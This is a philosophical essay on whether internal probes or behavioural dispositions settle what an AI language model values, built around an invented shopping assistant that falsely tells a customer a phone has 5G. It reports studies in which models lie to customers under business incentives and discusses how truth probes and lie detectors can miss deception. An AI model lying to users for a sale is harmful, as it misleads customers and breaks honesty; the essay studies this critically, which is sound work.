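# Superficialism about valuing and the evidence from inside AI models

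## The question and the tools behind it

Superficialism about valuing is the view in the philosophy of mind that a person values something, such as honesty, if they are disposed to act, think and feel in the ways typical of someone who values it. Nothing further about their inner workings matters. The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel takes this approach to attitudes in general. *A Dispositional Approach to Attitudes* (Schwitzgebel, 2012) lists valuing kindness over intelligence alongside believing, hoping and hating jazz.

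Researchers can now inspect and alter the internal states of AI language models in far more detail than those of a human brain, and what they find inside a model sometimes conflicts with its output. Does such a finding settle what the model values, or is it only evidence of how the model is disposed to behave?

In an invented example, an online shop gives its AI shopping assistant a product sheet that lists a certain phone as lacking 5G. A customer asks whether the phone has 5G, and the assistant says it does. A researcher then applies a truth probe, a small statistical tool for telling true statements from false ones, to the numbers the assistant computed internally while producing the reply, and the probe outputs "false".

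Real models behave much like this. Huan, Prabhudesai and colleagues (2025), in *Can LLMs Lie?*, studied a model playing a salesperson who knows a product's weaknesses and wants to sell it no matter what. They distinguish lying from hallucination, in which a model produces a falsehood without knowing it is false. In the phone case, the product sheet helps draw the same distinction because it makes ignorance an unlikely explanation.

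*Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception in LLM Agents Under Conflicting Incentives* (2026) reports a larger test of eighteen models working as customer-service agents for companies that preferred not to give customers what they were owed. Before each conversation, the researchers asked the model what the customer was entitled to, with no customer present and no business pressure. They scored the conversation only if the model had answered correctly. Given a business incentive but no instruction to lie, the models lied in about a quarter of the scored conversations on average. GPT-5.5 never lied, while DeepSeek-V4-Pro lied in just over half of its scored conversations.

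### A language model and its activations

A language model is a program that takes in text and produces more text, one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Developers train it rather than writing its rules by hand. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) explains that they build a network of simple processing nodes in layers, and a training procedure adjusts the strengths of the connections between the nodes, called weights, when the network makes mistakes. Pre-training on billions or trillions of examples produces a base model with a broad range of information. In post-training, developers refine the base model for use by training it further on chosen examples, or by rewarding the outputs that people prefer and penalising the others. The shop may have done none of this itself, because a company can build its chatbot on another company's model.

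Post-training also gives the assistant its character. In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) describe it as teaching the model to adopt the persona of a helpful, harmless and honest assistant, while the model remains able to play other characters. When a model playing a flat-earther says that the Earth is flat, it is unclear whose beliefs the statement must contradict to count as a lie. They define a lie as a statement that contradicts what the default assistant believes. The phone case avoids this difficulty because the shop has not asked the assistant to play another character.

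A model's weights usually stay fixed after training, but its activations, the numbers it computes while processing an input, change with each input. At every layer, each token has its own list of these numbers, called a vector, and each layer adds to the vector it receives from the layer before. The vector has 8,192 entries in Llama 3.3 70B, the Meta model used for the main experiments in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2026).

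The difference between weights and activations matters for a question about values. Chalmers (2025), in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, distinguishes attitudes that are active at a given moment, which a neural network would encode in its activations, from standing attitudes, which it would encode in its weights. For example, a person has a standing belief that Paris is the capital of France, even while asleep. Valuing truth is also a standing attitude, but the researcher in the phone case has measured something momentary.

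### Reading activations with a probe

A linear probe is about as simple as a classifier can be. It multiplies each entry of the activation vector x by a number of its own, adds up the results and then adds a constant:

score = w·x + b

The multipliers w define a direction in the space of possible activations, and b shifts the cut-off. In a truth probe, a positive score can mean "true" and a negative one "false". In a simplified example where x has only three entries, (1.5, −2, 0.5), w is (−0.6, 0.4, 1) and b is 0.1, the score is −0.9 − 0.8 + 0.5 + 0.1 = −1.1, so the probe's output is "false". Logistic regression, a common type of probe, also converts the score into a probability with the formula 1/(1 + e^(−score)), which here gives about 0.25 for "true".

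Researchers find w and b from labelled examples. *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior* (Friedman and Duede, 2026) gives the examples "China is bigger than the Vatican", labelled true, and "Russia is smaller than Hungary", labelled false. Researchers run many such sentences through the model, save the activations from one layer, and fit w and b so that the scores match the labels as closely as possible. The probe receives only the activations. If it then sorts new statements correctly, researchers commonly infer that the model represents truth and falsity at that layer.

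Researchers usually report a probe's performance as an AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). This is the chance that the probe gives a randomly chosen true statement a higher score than a randomly chosen false one. If two true statements score 2.1 and 0.4, and two false ones score 0.9 and −1.3, the probe ranks three of the four possible pairs correctly, so its AUROC is 0.75. A perfect probe gets 1 and a coin toss gets 0.5. Below 0.5, the probe tends to score false statements higher than true ones, so swapping the labels "true" and "false" would improve it. Ying and colleagues' probes scored above 0.95 on new examples of the material they were fitted to, but probes fitted to ordinary true and false statements scored only about 0.55 on lies that a model tells to agree with a user. One probe, fitted to a setting in which the user expects falsehoods, scored about 0.28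 on ordinary statements.

A probe with a high AUROC can still miss many cases, because AUROC is not measured at any one cut-off. *AgentDecept* (2026) reports an AUROC of 0.979 for a probe that looks for falsification by AI agents. With the cut-off set to allow false alarms on 2% of neutral turns, the probe caught 56.8% of the runs that contained falsification. At 1%, it caught 18.9%. The activations came from GLM-4.7-Flash as it reprocessed records of what a Gemini model had done, so the probe was detecting signs of falsification in the record, not the internal state of the model that did the falsifying.

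### Changing activations by steering

A probe leaves the model as it was. Steering changes the activations while the model runs, by adding a chosen vector to them:

x becomes x + c·v

Here v is the steering vector, and c sets the strength and direction of the push. Huan and colleagues built a steering vector for lying from 200 pairs of prompts. In each pair, one prompt was designed to draw an untruthful statement from the model and the other a truthful one. They took the difference in activations within each pair and extracted the main direction that these differences shared. Adding this vector with a positive c pushes the model towards lying, and a negative c pushes it towards honesty.

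Interventions of this general kind help answer a standing objection to probes, which Chalmers discusses. A probe may pick up a pattern that accompanies some fact even though the model doesn't use that pattern. Chalmers describes how researchers addressed this objection in a network trained to play the board game Othello. They changed the activation pattern that a probe associated with a black tile on a given square to match the pattern for a white tile. The network's moves then changed to suit a white tile. This is better evidence that the pattern represents the state of the board than the probe's accuracy alone.

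The probe's own response to steering is much less informative. By the probe formula, steering adds c times w·v to the score, so the score must change unless w·v is zero. Researchers have to test whether the model's behaviour also changes.

### What makes it so, and how anyone could tell

Suppose that the probe has worked properly and the assistant does represent its own reply as false. The question of constitution is what would make it true that the assistant values truth, or that it does not. The question of evidence is how anyone could find out. These questions are distinct, just as a thermometer reading is evidence of a fever but is not the fever itself. Heating or breaking the thermometer does not change whether the patient has a fever.

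In *Superficialism about Belief, and How We Will Decide That Robots “Believe”*, Schwitzgebel defines superficialism as the view that superficial facts about a thing, meaning some class of readily observed facts, entirely determine whether it has a certain property. By "determine" he means constitute; covariance is not enough. Suppose, for example, that some activation pattern appeared in every model that values truth and in no other. A probe for that pattern would identify these models perfectly, and a superficialist could rely on it fully while denying that the pattern is any part of valuing truth.

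The thermometer comparison is imperfect because a reading is an effect of the fever, whereas activations help to produce what the assistant says. Schwitzgebel's comparison with personality traits allows for this causal role. Extraverts' brains are responsible for their sociable dispositions, but being an extravert consists in having those dispositions, so a creature with a radically different brain and the same dispositions would be just as extraverted. His version of the view, liberal dispositionalism, counts felt experience and patterns of thought as part of the surface along with behaviour, but places neural states below it. Activations are the closest thing a language model has to neural states.

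An example in Pober and Schwitzgebel's *When Is a Theory Superficial?* (2025) shows that a superficialist view can allow for causes. We call a substance poison because of what it does to people who swallow it, and cyanide because of what it is made of. A positive chemical test for cyanide is excellent evidence that a drink is poisonous, but a drink without cyanide can be poisonous too.

Other philosophers think attitudes require more internal structure. *AI Wellbeing* (2025) orders theories of belief and desire by how much of it they require, from dispositionalism to representationalism, on which having an attitude means having an internal representation with the right content and causal role. These philosophers disagree about what constitutes an attitude, which does not by itself settle how reliable any probe is. A superficialist can therefore trust today's probes while a representationalist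 doubts them.

### From a probe reading to a verdict about values

The tempting line of thought about the shopping assistant runs as follows.

1. The probe shows that the assistant represents the statement "this phone has 5G" as false.
2. The assistant asserts that the phone has 5G.
3. So the assistant knowingly says something false.
4. So the assistant does not value truth, or it values something else more, such as making the sale.
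5. The internal state settles this, whatever else the assistant is disposed to do.

A superficialist can accept steps 1 to 4 as defeasible, meaning reasonable conclusions that further facts could overturn. The transcript establishes step 2. Step 1 depends on the probe measuring what it is named for, and *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) points out that high accuracy does not guarantee this.

Step 3 adds the word "knowingly". For a superficialist, the assistant knows that the phone lacks 5G if it is disposed to treat that as a fact, for example by telling the shop's staff when they ask or by leaving the phone off a list of 5G phones. The probe reading makes it more likely that the assistant has such dispositions, but researchers can also check for them directly, as the customer-service researchers did with their question before each conversation. In a small side study of two models, the customer-service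 researchers also decoded a signal about the customer's entitlement from the models' internal states, but they cautioned against reading it as a direct measure of belief or intent.

The move to step 4 is shakier because it infers a standing attitude from one reply, and people who value honesty sometimes lie. The step also combines the conclusion that the assistant values the sale more than truth with the conclusion that it doesn't value truth. An assistant that values the sale more may still value truth, just as someone who breaks a promise to reach a sick child may still value keeping promises.

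Superficialism denies step 5. Two assistants might give the same false answer about the phone, with the same reading on the same probe. One corrects itself as soon as the customer asks again, volunteers the faults of other products, and advises against purchases that would not suit the buyer. The other repeats the claim under questioning and invents features for half the catalogue. According to step 5, both must get the same verdict because the internal state that settles it is the same. A superficialist will say that the first assistant comes much closer to valuing truth than the second. On this view, the shared reading is evidence that the first assistant's other conduct outweighs and the second's supports.

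A representationalist could also reject step 5, on the grounds that a momentary state during one reply lacks the causal role that valuing requires. They could then keep looking inside the model for a state that has that role. The superficialist's objection would apply to that state too.

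## Valuing as a pattern of dispositions

For a superficialist, whether the shopping assistant values truth depends on how it would act in many situations besides the one in the transcript. But Schwitzgebel's general definition of superficialism, which applies to any property, does not specify which facts count as superficial.

One superficialist about cats, for example, might accept a robot as a cat if it looks and acts enough like one. Another might count internal organs as part of the surface and accept any good physical copy of a cat, whatever its DNA or ancestry. A superficialist about attitudes therefore has to specify which facts count as part of the surface.

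If a brain pattern occurred in exactly those people who have the dispositions of someone who values honesty, philosophers who identify valuing honesty with that pattern would agree with superficialists about which actual people value it. They would disagree only about possible beings that had either the pattern or the dispositions without the other, which is why so much of the argument concerns imaginary aliens.

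### Acting, feeling and thinking

A disposition concerns what would happen under certain conditions. Salt in a jar is soluble because it would dissolve if someone put it in water. *A Phenomenal, Dispositional Account of Belief* (Schwitzgebel, 2000) sorts the dispositions that make up a belief into behavioural, phenomenal and cognitive ones. *A Dispositionalist Approach to Desire and Valuing* (Schwitzgebel, 2024) uses the same three kinds for desire.

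His example is a father who wants his daughter to do well in school. Behavioural dispositions concern what the father would say and do, such as praising her when she succeeds. Phenomenal dispositions concern what he would consciously experience, such as pleasure at her successes and anxiety if she seemed to be neglecting her work. Cognitive dispositions are dispositions to enter further mental states, such as making plans around her schooling and rejecting any wish that she drop out to work in fashion.

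Schwitzgebel includes cognitive dispositions without appealing to internal structure by requiring that the further mental states they involve be definable through their own dispositions. A state counts as an intention to hire a tutor because of what the father would then do, feel and conclude. In principle, he thinks, one could eliminate all the cognitive terms at once by Ramsification. One writes down how all the states connect with each other and with behaviour and experience, replaces the name of each state with a variable while keeping the terms for behaviour and experience, and asserts that the person has some states or other that connect in this way.

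Low-level architecture, or how a system's basic parts process information, lies below the surface along with neural states, because any mechanism that supported the father's dispositions would do as well as his brain. A reader of Schwitzgebel's blog post *Dispositionalism vs. Representationalism* (2022) objected that everyone is a dispositionalist, since representationalists also need dispositions to explain how a belief differs from a desire. Schwitzgebel replied that he means dispositions of the whole person, such as being apt to feel surprise. A memory store's dispositions to interact with other parts of the mind belong to the store rather than the person.

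The reply matters for language models. A pattern of activations in one layer may be disposed to produce another pattern three layers later. A liberal dispositionalist counts this disposition of a part of the network towards what the model values only if it affects what the model as a whole would do, conclude or feel.

### All else being equal

An attitude's dispositional profile is the whole pattern of dispositions that people recognise as characteristic of it. Some dispositions are central to the profile and others marginal, and Schwitzgebel holds that no single one is necessary or sufficient. Someone has the attitude if they match its profile closely enough, and how close is enough depends on the purpose of the person describing them.

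The dispositions also hold only if all else is equal or normal. The father will not encourage his daughter to do her homework while the house is on fire, and this doesn't count against his wanting her to succeed. In another example, Joe believes there is beer in his fridge but stingily tells a thirsty guest there is none. Schwitzgebel lists a decision to lie among the conditions that excuse someone from saying what they believe. If Joe denied having beer with no wish to deceive, no outside pressure and no misunderstanding, his denial would count against the belief.

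In the phone case, the assistant can believe that the phone lacks 5G while telling the customer the opposite. But the lie still counts against the assistant valuing truth, because telling the truth even when lying would be advantageous is close to the centre of the dispositional profile of valuing truth. The wish to make a sale explains why the assistant did not say what it believed, but doesn't excuse it from caring whether it did.

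Schwitzgebel doubts that anyone can write a rule for telling excused failures from those that count. He suggests considering how wide a range of situations a failure covers and how much those situations matter. A person who lies only at gunpoint fails in a narrow and unusual range of situations, and the threat masks his disposition to tell the truth without removing it. A person who lies whenever it is profitable fails in the very situations where others want to know whether he values truth.

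He concedes that appeals to "all else being equal" can look like a dodge, but answers that ordinary scientific generalisations need them too. For example, a river erodes the outside bank of a bend unless the river is frozen. This is a fair answer for rivers, because people largely agree about which conditions are abnormal for them. It is less reassuring for a commercial chatbot. A defender of the shopping assistant might call pressure to sell an abnormal condition, but a shop's assistant is usually under that pressure.

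### How the view differs from behaviourism

Philosophical behaviourists also count as superficialists, because they hold that attitudes consist in actual and potential outward behaviour. Three well-known objections to behaviourism rely on the loose connection between behaviour and the mind. Hilary Putnam imagined "super-spartans", who feel pain but show almost no sign of it. Galen Strawson imagined "weather watchers", who have beliefs and desires about the weather but cannot act on them. Roderick Chisholm pointed out that what a belief leads someone to do depends on their other attitudes. For example, a man who believes that his aunt is about to arrive at the station will go there to meet her only if he wants to and knows the way.

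Schwitzgebel can accept all three. The weather watchers still have the experiences and trains of thought typical of believers, and their incapacity excuses the missing behaviour. Super-spartans likewise have the inner experiences, but also a strong interest in not showing them. Chisholm's point is no obstacle because Schwitzgebel was not trying to translate talk about the mind into talk about behaviour, so he can mention other beliefs and desires when he describes a profile.

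Daniel Dennett and Donald Davidson defended a related view called interpretationism. On this view, what someone believes and wants depends on how an interpreter could properly make sense of their behaviour in its surroundings. Schwitzgebel calls it a close cousin of his own position, with the crucial difference that interpretationists do not usually give conscious experience a prominent place. Suppose a husband does everything a devoted husband would do but feels only boredom. An interpreter who goes by behaviour could say without reservation that he values his marriage, while a liberal dispositionalist would say he lacks a large part of the dispositional profile for valuing it.

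Schwitzgebel also rejects intellectualism, the view that people's attitudes are the ones they would sincerely endorse. He thinks this view flatters people. A man who praises monogamy but repeatedly has affairs could take comfort in his monogamous values, though the people around him have more reason to care about how he lives. Similarly, a language model's disposition to say that it values honesty is one among many.

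### From belief to desire and valuing

In the 2012 paper on attitudes in general, Schwitzgebel uses marriage as an example of valuing. In his account, people who value their marriage willingly spend time on its difficulties, do not seriously consider affairs, and would accept some setbacks in their careers for it. They would be alarmed if their spouse's feelings seemed to change. Saying that they value the marriage is also part of the pattern, but a minor one.

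He does not treat valuing as a separate kind of state from desiring or believing. His example is a nineteen-year-old neighbour, whom he calls Ethan, who owned an expensive new pickup truck and said he could not afford a four-year university. Suppose Ethan's choices and feelings generally followed this pattern. We could say that he valued the truck over his education, thought it more important, or wanted it more. Philosophers usually put beliefs and desires in different categories, but here all three descriptions apply to nearly the same dispositions, with differences of emphasis.

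The 2024 post compares desiring and valuing to bravery and courage, which also overlap heavily. "Valuing" suggests something longer-lasting and closer to what a person would endorse on reflection, so it would be odd to say that someone values eating a slice of cake.

The overlap between valuing something and believing it valuable has limits. In an earlier blog post, *Desiring, Valuing and Believing Good* (2012), Schwitzgebel wrote that desiring something and believing that it would be good separate only in unusual psychological cases. Kubala (2017), in *Valuing and Believing Valuable*, regards a similar separation as ordinary, because people can judge any number of things valuable but their time and emotions limit how many they can value. A reader can judge the Icelandic sagas to be great literature and still be unmoved by them. Overlapping dispositional profiles can accommodate this reader,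 who would praise the sagas but would not miss them. Similarly, if a truth probe showed that a model represents "honesty is valuable" as true, this would support the claim that the model believes honesty valuable, but would give much weaker support to the claim that it values honesty.

Some desires last only minutes. A person who wants a beer now is disposed to go to the fridge and would be disappointed to find it empty, and these dispositions vanish once they have the beer. Schwitzgebel thinks such a desire differs from a long-term one only in duration. He calls a feeling that comes without the other dispositions a "wraith" of a desire. For example, a man might sincerely declare his love while having almost none of the dispositions of someone in love. An activation pattern that appears briefly while a model writes one reply, and makes no difference to anything else the model would do, would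 be a poor candidate for valuing for much the same reason.

Schwitzgebel also refuses to count desires. He thinks asking how many a person has is like asking how many shapes a complicated figure roughly resembles. A person can match any number of profiles without having a separate internal state for each, just as a figure can resemble any number of shapes without having a separate part for each. This is partly why he disagrees with representationalists, whom he accuses in *Dispositionalism, Yay! Representationalism, Boo!* of mistaking a cartoon sketch of the mind for its real architecture.

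### In-between valuing

A dieter looking at a chocolate cake feels the urge to eat it and may reach for it. He also looks away, tells himself that he shouldn't, and sincerely says that he wants to resist. Schwitzgebel describes him as having some of the dispositions of someone who wants the cake and some of those of someone who doesn't, rather than as having two conflicting desires. A person can similarly be extraverted in some ways and introverted in others.

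In-between valuing is the corresponding condition for values. A person matches much of the profile for valuing something but also misses much of it, so neither "she values it" nor "she does not value it" is right. Schwitzgebel describes two women who keep eating junk food. He uses them to discuss belief, but they also illustrate valuing. The first keeps the food out of her house, regrets her lapses and asks friends for help. The second happily fills her trolley with sweets, laughs at people who eat kale, and only rarely admits that she ought to eat better. We can reasonably say that the first woman values her health, or is at least somewhere in between, while the second matches very little of the profile.

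Being in between differs from being uncertain or hard to read. In another of Schwitzgebel's examples, Geraldine sincerely denies to friends that her son smokes marijuana, yet she is suspicious when he comes home late with bloodshot eyes, and in some moods she admits to her therapist that he does. An observer could know everything about how she would act, think and feel and still have no simple answer to whether she believes he smokes. Schwitzgebel holds that there is no further fact about what she really believes.

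On his view, a probe could reveal a model's untested dispositions, but if researchers already knew the model's whole mixture of truthful and deceptive dispositions, no evidence from inside it could show which of them expressed its real values.

### Whether the arguments for belief also work for valuing

Schwitzgebel's intuitive defence of superficialism about belief starts with an alien whose internal architecture is as different as possible from a human's. The alien recoils from an advertisement for plaid dungarees, would never buy a pair except as a joke, and thinks less of anyone who wears them. He suggests that most people would happily say it believes plaid dungarees are hideous. His second case is a being with human-like architecture that has no tendency, not even a masked one, to avoid plaid dungarees, call them hideous or think badly of people who wear them. It seems wrong to say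 that this being believes they are hideous.

Schwitzgebel illustrates valuing with his own example, in which visitors from Beta Hydri trade two ounces of gold for one of molybdenum. They feel a pleasant swelling in their shoulders when they succeed in such a trade, daydream about going home with loads of molybdenum, and judge that others who make the trade have done well. Although nobody knows anything about their biology, it is natural to say that they value molybdenum over gold, at least as natural as it was to say that the other alien had a belief.

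The reversed case is less secure. We can imagine a man whose brain contains whatever structure a deep account requires for valuing his marriage, but who gives the marriage no time, would not mind if it ended, and has no excuse. Few people would say that he values it. But if a severely depressed mother feels nothing for her children for months and does little for them, her friends may well say that she still values them. A superficialist can reply that the illness excuses the missing dispositions, and point to how she would act and feel if it lifted. A defender of a deep account can reply that her friends mean that something inside her has survived the illness. Feelings and motivation can fail for long periods without the person's values seeming to change, so the superficialist has to rely more on excuses for valuing than for belief.

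The pragmatic defence starts from why people care what others believe. Schwitzgebel imagines two friends with the same dispositions concerning plaid dungarees but different deep architectures. Trina believes that the dungarees are hideous, while Jordan "schmelieves" it, a word invented for his case. We would soon want a third word for what Trina and Jordan have in common, since we would need to know that to avoid buying either of them the wrong birthday present. We would also use it for new acquaintances whose architecture we don't know. We would use the third word for most of the purposes "believe" serves now, and Schwitzgebel concludes that it captures what we meant, or should have meant, by "believe" all along.

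Much of this applies to valuing. An employer looking for a truthful bookkeeper would have no reason to prefer a candidate who values honesty to one who "schmalues" it, if both would act, think and feel alike in every situation. But people also judge motives when they talk about values. *Virtue Ethics* (2003), in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, holds that someone who deals honestly only from fear of being caught is not acting as an honest person does. In most cases, though, the motive is part of the pattern of dispositions rather than something deeper. Such a person would cheat if certain of getting away with it, and would probably not mind hearing that a colleague had cheated. A critic of superficialism would need two people whose motives differ although they would never differ in any action, thought or feeling, and it is hard to say what that difference would consist in.

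Valuing resembles a personality trait more closely than belief does. The encyclopedia describes honesty as a "multi-track disposition": someone who values honesty prefers honest friends, brings up their children to be honest, and is not amused by certain stories of trickery. It also says that attributing such a trait on the basis of one action, or even a series of similar ones, is reckless. Believing that a phone lacks 5G involves no such range of dispositions. Schwitzgebel notes that some attitudes, such as loving children, could just as easily be narrow personality traits.

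But the comparison persuades only people who already think that traits are patterns of dispositions. Schwitzgebel acknowledges an unresolved dispute between role functionalists, who would identify extraversion with having some state or other that produces sociable dispositions, and realizer functionalists, who would identify it with the particular state that produces them. A critic who takes the realizer view of extraversion will take the same view of valuing.

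### Belief* and valuing*

Since nobody knows whether language models have conscious experiences, Schwitzgebel introduces "belief*" (pronounced "belief-star") for belief with no commitment to consciousness. A system has a belief* if it has the right behavioural dispositions, plus cognitive dispositions that networks of behavioural ones can characterise. A language model might believe* a proposition P, such as "Paris is the capital of France", under five conditions:

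1. Asked directly about P, it would consistently produce P or something to the same effect.
2. It would frequently produce P when P is relevant to something else it is writing.
3. It would rarely deny P, profess ignorance of P, or deny anything that follows straightforwardly from P and its other beliefs*.
4. When P and its other beliefs* straightforwardly imply Q, and Q matters to the truth of what it is about to write, it would commonly produce Q or enter a state that makes it easier to produce Q later.
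5. These dispositions are fairly stable unless the model receives new evidence against P.

Once experience is removed, everything on the list rests on behaviour. Schwitzgebel accepts that this amounts to behaviourism about belief*, though not about belief. The only internal item is a state that makes Q easier to produce, and any mechanism with that effect would qualify, whether or not it resembled a sentence stored in memory.

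In March 2025, he asked Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an Anthropic model, which element is two places to the right of manganese on the periodic table. It answered iron, then reasoned its way to cobalt in the same reply. He concluded that models of that time generally lacked beliefs* on such matters, but came close enough to having them on widely known facts such as the capital of France. He expected this to change fast.

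The conditions describe a sincere speaker. The shopping assistant denies that the phone lacks 5G, so on a strict reading it would not believe* that the phone lacks 5G, and it could not be lying. Schwitzgebel's exemption for Joe solves this problem, because denials then count against a belief* only if the model is not trying to deceive. The customer-service researchers questioned the model before each conversation, which is one way to check what a model believes* when it has nothing to gain from lying.

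Valuing* is valuing with the same commitment removed. The conditions below are an adaptation of Schwitzgebel's list, not his own proposal, and they draw on the encyclopedia's description of honesty. A language model values* truthfulness if:

1. Asked a direct question, it would consistently give the answer that it believes*, or openly decline to answer, even when a falsehood would help it complete its task or please the listener.
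2. It would frequently volunteer truths that the listener needs but has not asked for, and correct its own errors.
3. It would rarely assert what it disbelieves*, mislead people with carefully selected truths, or deny having done either.
4. When a decision involves possible deception, such as a choice between two sales plans, it would commonly treat the deception as a strong reason against an option, or enter a state that makes it easier to act on that reason later.
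5. These dispositions are fairly stable across topics, listeners and levels of supervision, unless there is a reason to depart from them that people who value truthfulness would accept, such as a request for fiction.

The main change is the mention of what the model must give up. A model can show that it believes* Paris is the capital of France by answering an easy question. Valuing* truthfulness shows most clearly when telling the truth means giving up something the model is otherwise disposed to pursue. The exception for new evidence is also gone, because a value does not depend on evidence in the way a factual belief does. Its replacement relies on human judgement about which reasons are acceptable, so it will be vague in places. Schwitzgebel regards the same imprecision in his own conditions as an advantage.

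### Applying the conditions to the phone

If the assistant believes* that the phone lacks 5G, its reply is one failure to answer truthfully under pressure to sell. The transcript contains no evidence about how it treats other listeners, what it volunteers, or how it chooses between honest and deceptive plans. To find out, a researcher could have the customer ask again and explain that they need 5G for work, have a member of staff ask the same question, and ask the assistant to choose between an accurate product page and a misleading one that would sell more phones. The researcher could run each test with and without a notice that someone will review the conversation.

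Suppose the assistant is truthful with staff but lies to customers whenever a sale depends on it. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Character* similarly says that we would probably not call a person honest if they told the truth to friends but consistently lied to parents and teachers. The assistant's honesty with staff does little to make up for its lies to customers, since staff give it no reason to lie.

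People often fall short of what they value, so someone can value honesty and still sometimes lie. The junk-food eater who regrets her lapses differs from the cheerful eater mainly in what she does before and after them. Similarly, an assistant that gave the customer a false answer would be a plausible case of in-between valuing* if it told the customer the truth before the payment went through, or reported the false answer when staff reviewed the day's sales. If it hid the false answer from staff as well, it would show little of the dispositional profile of valuing honesty.

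The customer-service experiment described earlier covers one part of this profile, honesty when there is a business incentive to deceive. DeepSeek-V4-Pro lied frequently, which is strong evidence that it doesn't match this part, while GPT-5.5's clean record is some evidence that it does. But each model's actions in those conversations were similar, and the Stanford encyclopedia's warning about relying on a series of similar actions applies to good records as well as bad ones.

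### The felt side of valuing

Removing conscious experience takes more away from valuing than from belief. Kubala discusses the philosopher Samuel Scheffler's account, which sets four necessary conditions for valuing something for its own sake, two of them about emotion. People who value opera believe that it is valuable. They are susceptible to emotions about it, such as disappointment when bad weather cancels a performance, and they experience these emotions as appropriate. They also treat facts about opera as reasons for action.

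Kubala would drop the condition about belief and keep the rest. In his example, Rafael thinks professional sport worthless, then spends the 2008 European football championship in Munich. He starts following the players, watches matches in pubs, and is frustrated when Spain scores in the final. Kubala argues that Rafael values football even if he still says it is not a worthy pursuit, and bases this verdict in large part on Rafael's feelings. Rossi et al. go further and hold that to value something is to have a sentiment towards it.

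Experiences are a smaller part of believing that a phone lacks 5G. Someone with that belief might feel mild surprise on seeing a 5G symbol on the screen, but most of the profile concerns what they would say, do and infer. Even so, Schwitzgebel thinks that an entity with no experiences at all could at best be an in-between believer. By the same reasoning, a language model with no experiences could at best be an in-between case of valuing. It would be further from a full match than in the case of belief, because experiences are a larger and more central part of the profile for valuing. On Scheffler's account, if the emotions that valuing requires have to be felt, such a model values nothing, however truthfully it behaves.

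Researchers may not know for a long time whether any model has experiences. Schwitzgebel expects that they will not agree on a test, because every test will depend on assumptions about consciousness that some of them reject. Until they agree, a model could meet all the conditions for valuing* truthfulness, and it would still be unclear whether it values truthfulness in the full sense. A customer who only wants to know whether the phone has 5G can still rely on a model that values* truthfulness.

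Evidence that the model has experiences could count against it as well as for it. Schwitzgebel thinks that reversed feelings, such as secret delight at the sight of dungarees, would seriously undercut the case for saying that someone believes dungarees are hideous. Similarly, if the assistant turned out to feel pleasure whenever a customer believed something false, it would fit the profile for valuing truth much less well than its years of truthful answers had suggested.

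## Accounts that make internal structure part of valuing

Critics of superficialism think it mistakes the effects of valuing for valuing itself. A man who values his marriage spends time on it and worries when it goes badly. On their view, he does these things because of a state inside him, and that state is his valuing. A deep account is a view that makes a particular kind of internal structure part of what an attitude is. If a deep account is right, researchers who look inside a model could in principle find its values there, as well as evidence of what it would do.

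Philosophers have developed deep accounts mainly of belief and desire. Schwitzgebel thinks valuing overlaps heavily with both, so a good argument for a deep account of either counts against his account of valuing.

### Beliefs as stored representations

Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum (2017), in *Against dispositionalism*, defend a form of representationalism about belief. They hold that believing something means standing in a certain relation to a mental representation that, like a sentence, has parts and a grammar. On this view, the thoughts that tigers have stripes and that tigers are orange are both about tigers because they share a part. The relation counts as belief, rather than hope or desire, because of psychological laws about how people acquire, store and change their beliefs. This second claim is a form of psychofunctionalism, the view that the science of the mind, rather than common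 sense, determines what each kind of mental state is.

Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum's evidence that beliefs have grammar includes a card-sorting experiment. People told to pick out the spades and clubs work faster and make fewer mistakes than people told to pick out the cards that are not diamonds and not hearts, though both instructions cover the same cards. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum explain the difference by the form of the sorters' beliefs about their task, since the second belief contains negations, which take time to process. A dispositionalist could describe one belief as a disposition to sort quickly and the other as a disposition to sort slowly, but they object that this leaves open where those dispositions come from.

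Their best-known example of a psychological law comes from a 1959 experiment by Leon Festinger and James Carlsmith. People spent time on a pointless task, turning knobs. The experimenters then paid them either $1 or $20 to tell the next participants that it was fun. Those who received $1 later said they had liked the task more than those who received $20 did. On the usual explanation, $20 was reason enough to lie, but lying for $1 clashed with people's belief that they were good. They relieved the discomfort by coming to believe that the task had been fun.

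Another experiment is closer to valuing. People rank a set of albums, then choose one of two they ranked about equally to take home. When they rank the albums again, they tend to put the chosen one higher and the rejected one lower. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum report that this happens only in people who have forgotten their original rankings, and that the effect is larger in people with amnesia. If so, people's preferences change through a process they are unaware of and would not have guessed.

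These findings show that attitudes follow laws that common sense does not reveal, but they don't show that attitudes are representations, because a pattern of dispositions can also change in surprising ways. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum need the further claim that only representations could explain the laws. Schwitzgebel objects that laws of this kind belong to the science of humans, or perhaps of mammals. If a belief has to obey them, an alien or an AI that never rationalised lies it was paid little to tell might have no beliefs, however well it kept track of the facts.

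### What would make a representation a desire

Representationalists often say that a belief is a representation in the "belief box" and a desire is one in the "desire box". The same representation can go in either. If "the customer knows the truth about the phone" is in the shopping assistant's belief box, the assistant believes the customer already knows it. If it is in the desire box, the assistant is trying to make it true. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum dislike the metaphor because it suggests a single storage place. The boxes stand for what a representation does, wherever it is stored.

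To find a desire box in a network, researchers would therefore need to find a representation with the right content and show that it works as a goal. Chalmers explains why content is not enough. If the concepts "kill" and "humans" are active in a system, it could be representing "kill humans" or "don't kill humans". Even a complete proposition could be a goal, a belief or a supposition. Chalmers also notes that probing does not obviously extend from beliefs to goals, because researchers usually have no independent record of a system's goals to use for labeling examples. But some researchers have since trained probes on models' choices between tasks.

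Some AI systems have something like a desire box that anyone can read. *AI Wellbeing* describes language agents, which combine a language model with a program that keeps written records of the agent's observations, plans and goals. The description of one such agent, in a simulated town called Smallville, included the goal of planning a Valentine's Day party. The program supplied this goal to the language model whenever the agent made plans, and the agent invited other residents and asked what activities they would like.

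Such agents appear to meet three conditions that Jerry Fodor, a leading representationalist, set out for having beliefs and desires. Their states have content, their states have causal powers, and common-sense generalisations about belief and desire are largely true of them. The second and third conditions matter as much as the first. Suppose the shop wrote "You want customers to know the truth" into its assistant's records, and the assistant went on lying whenever a lie would sell a phone. The sentence would have the right content, but a representationalist would have no reason to call it a desire, because it would not affect the assistant's behaviour as a desire would.

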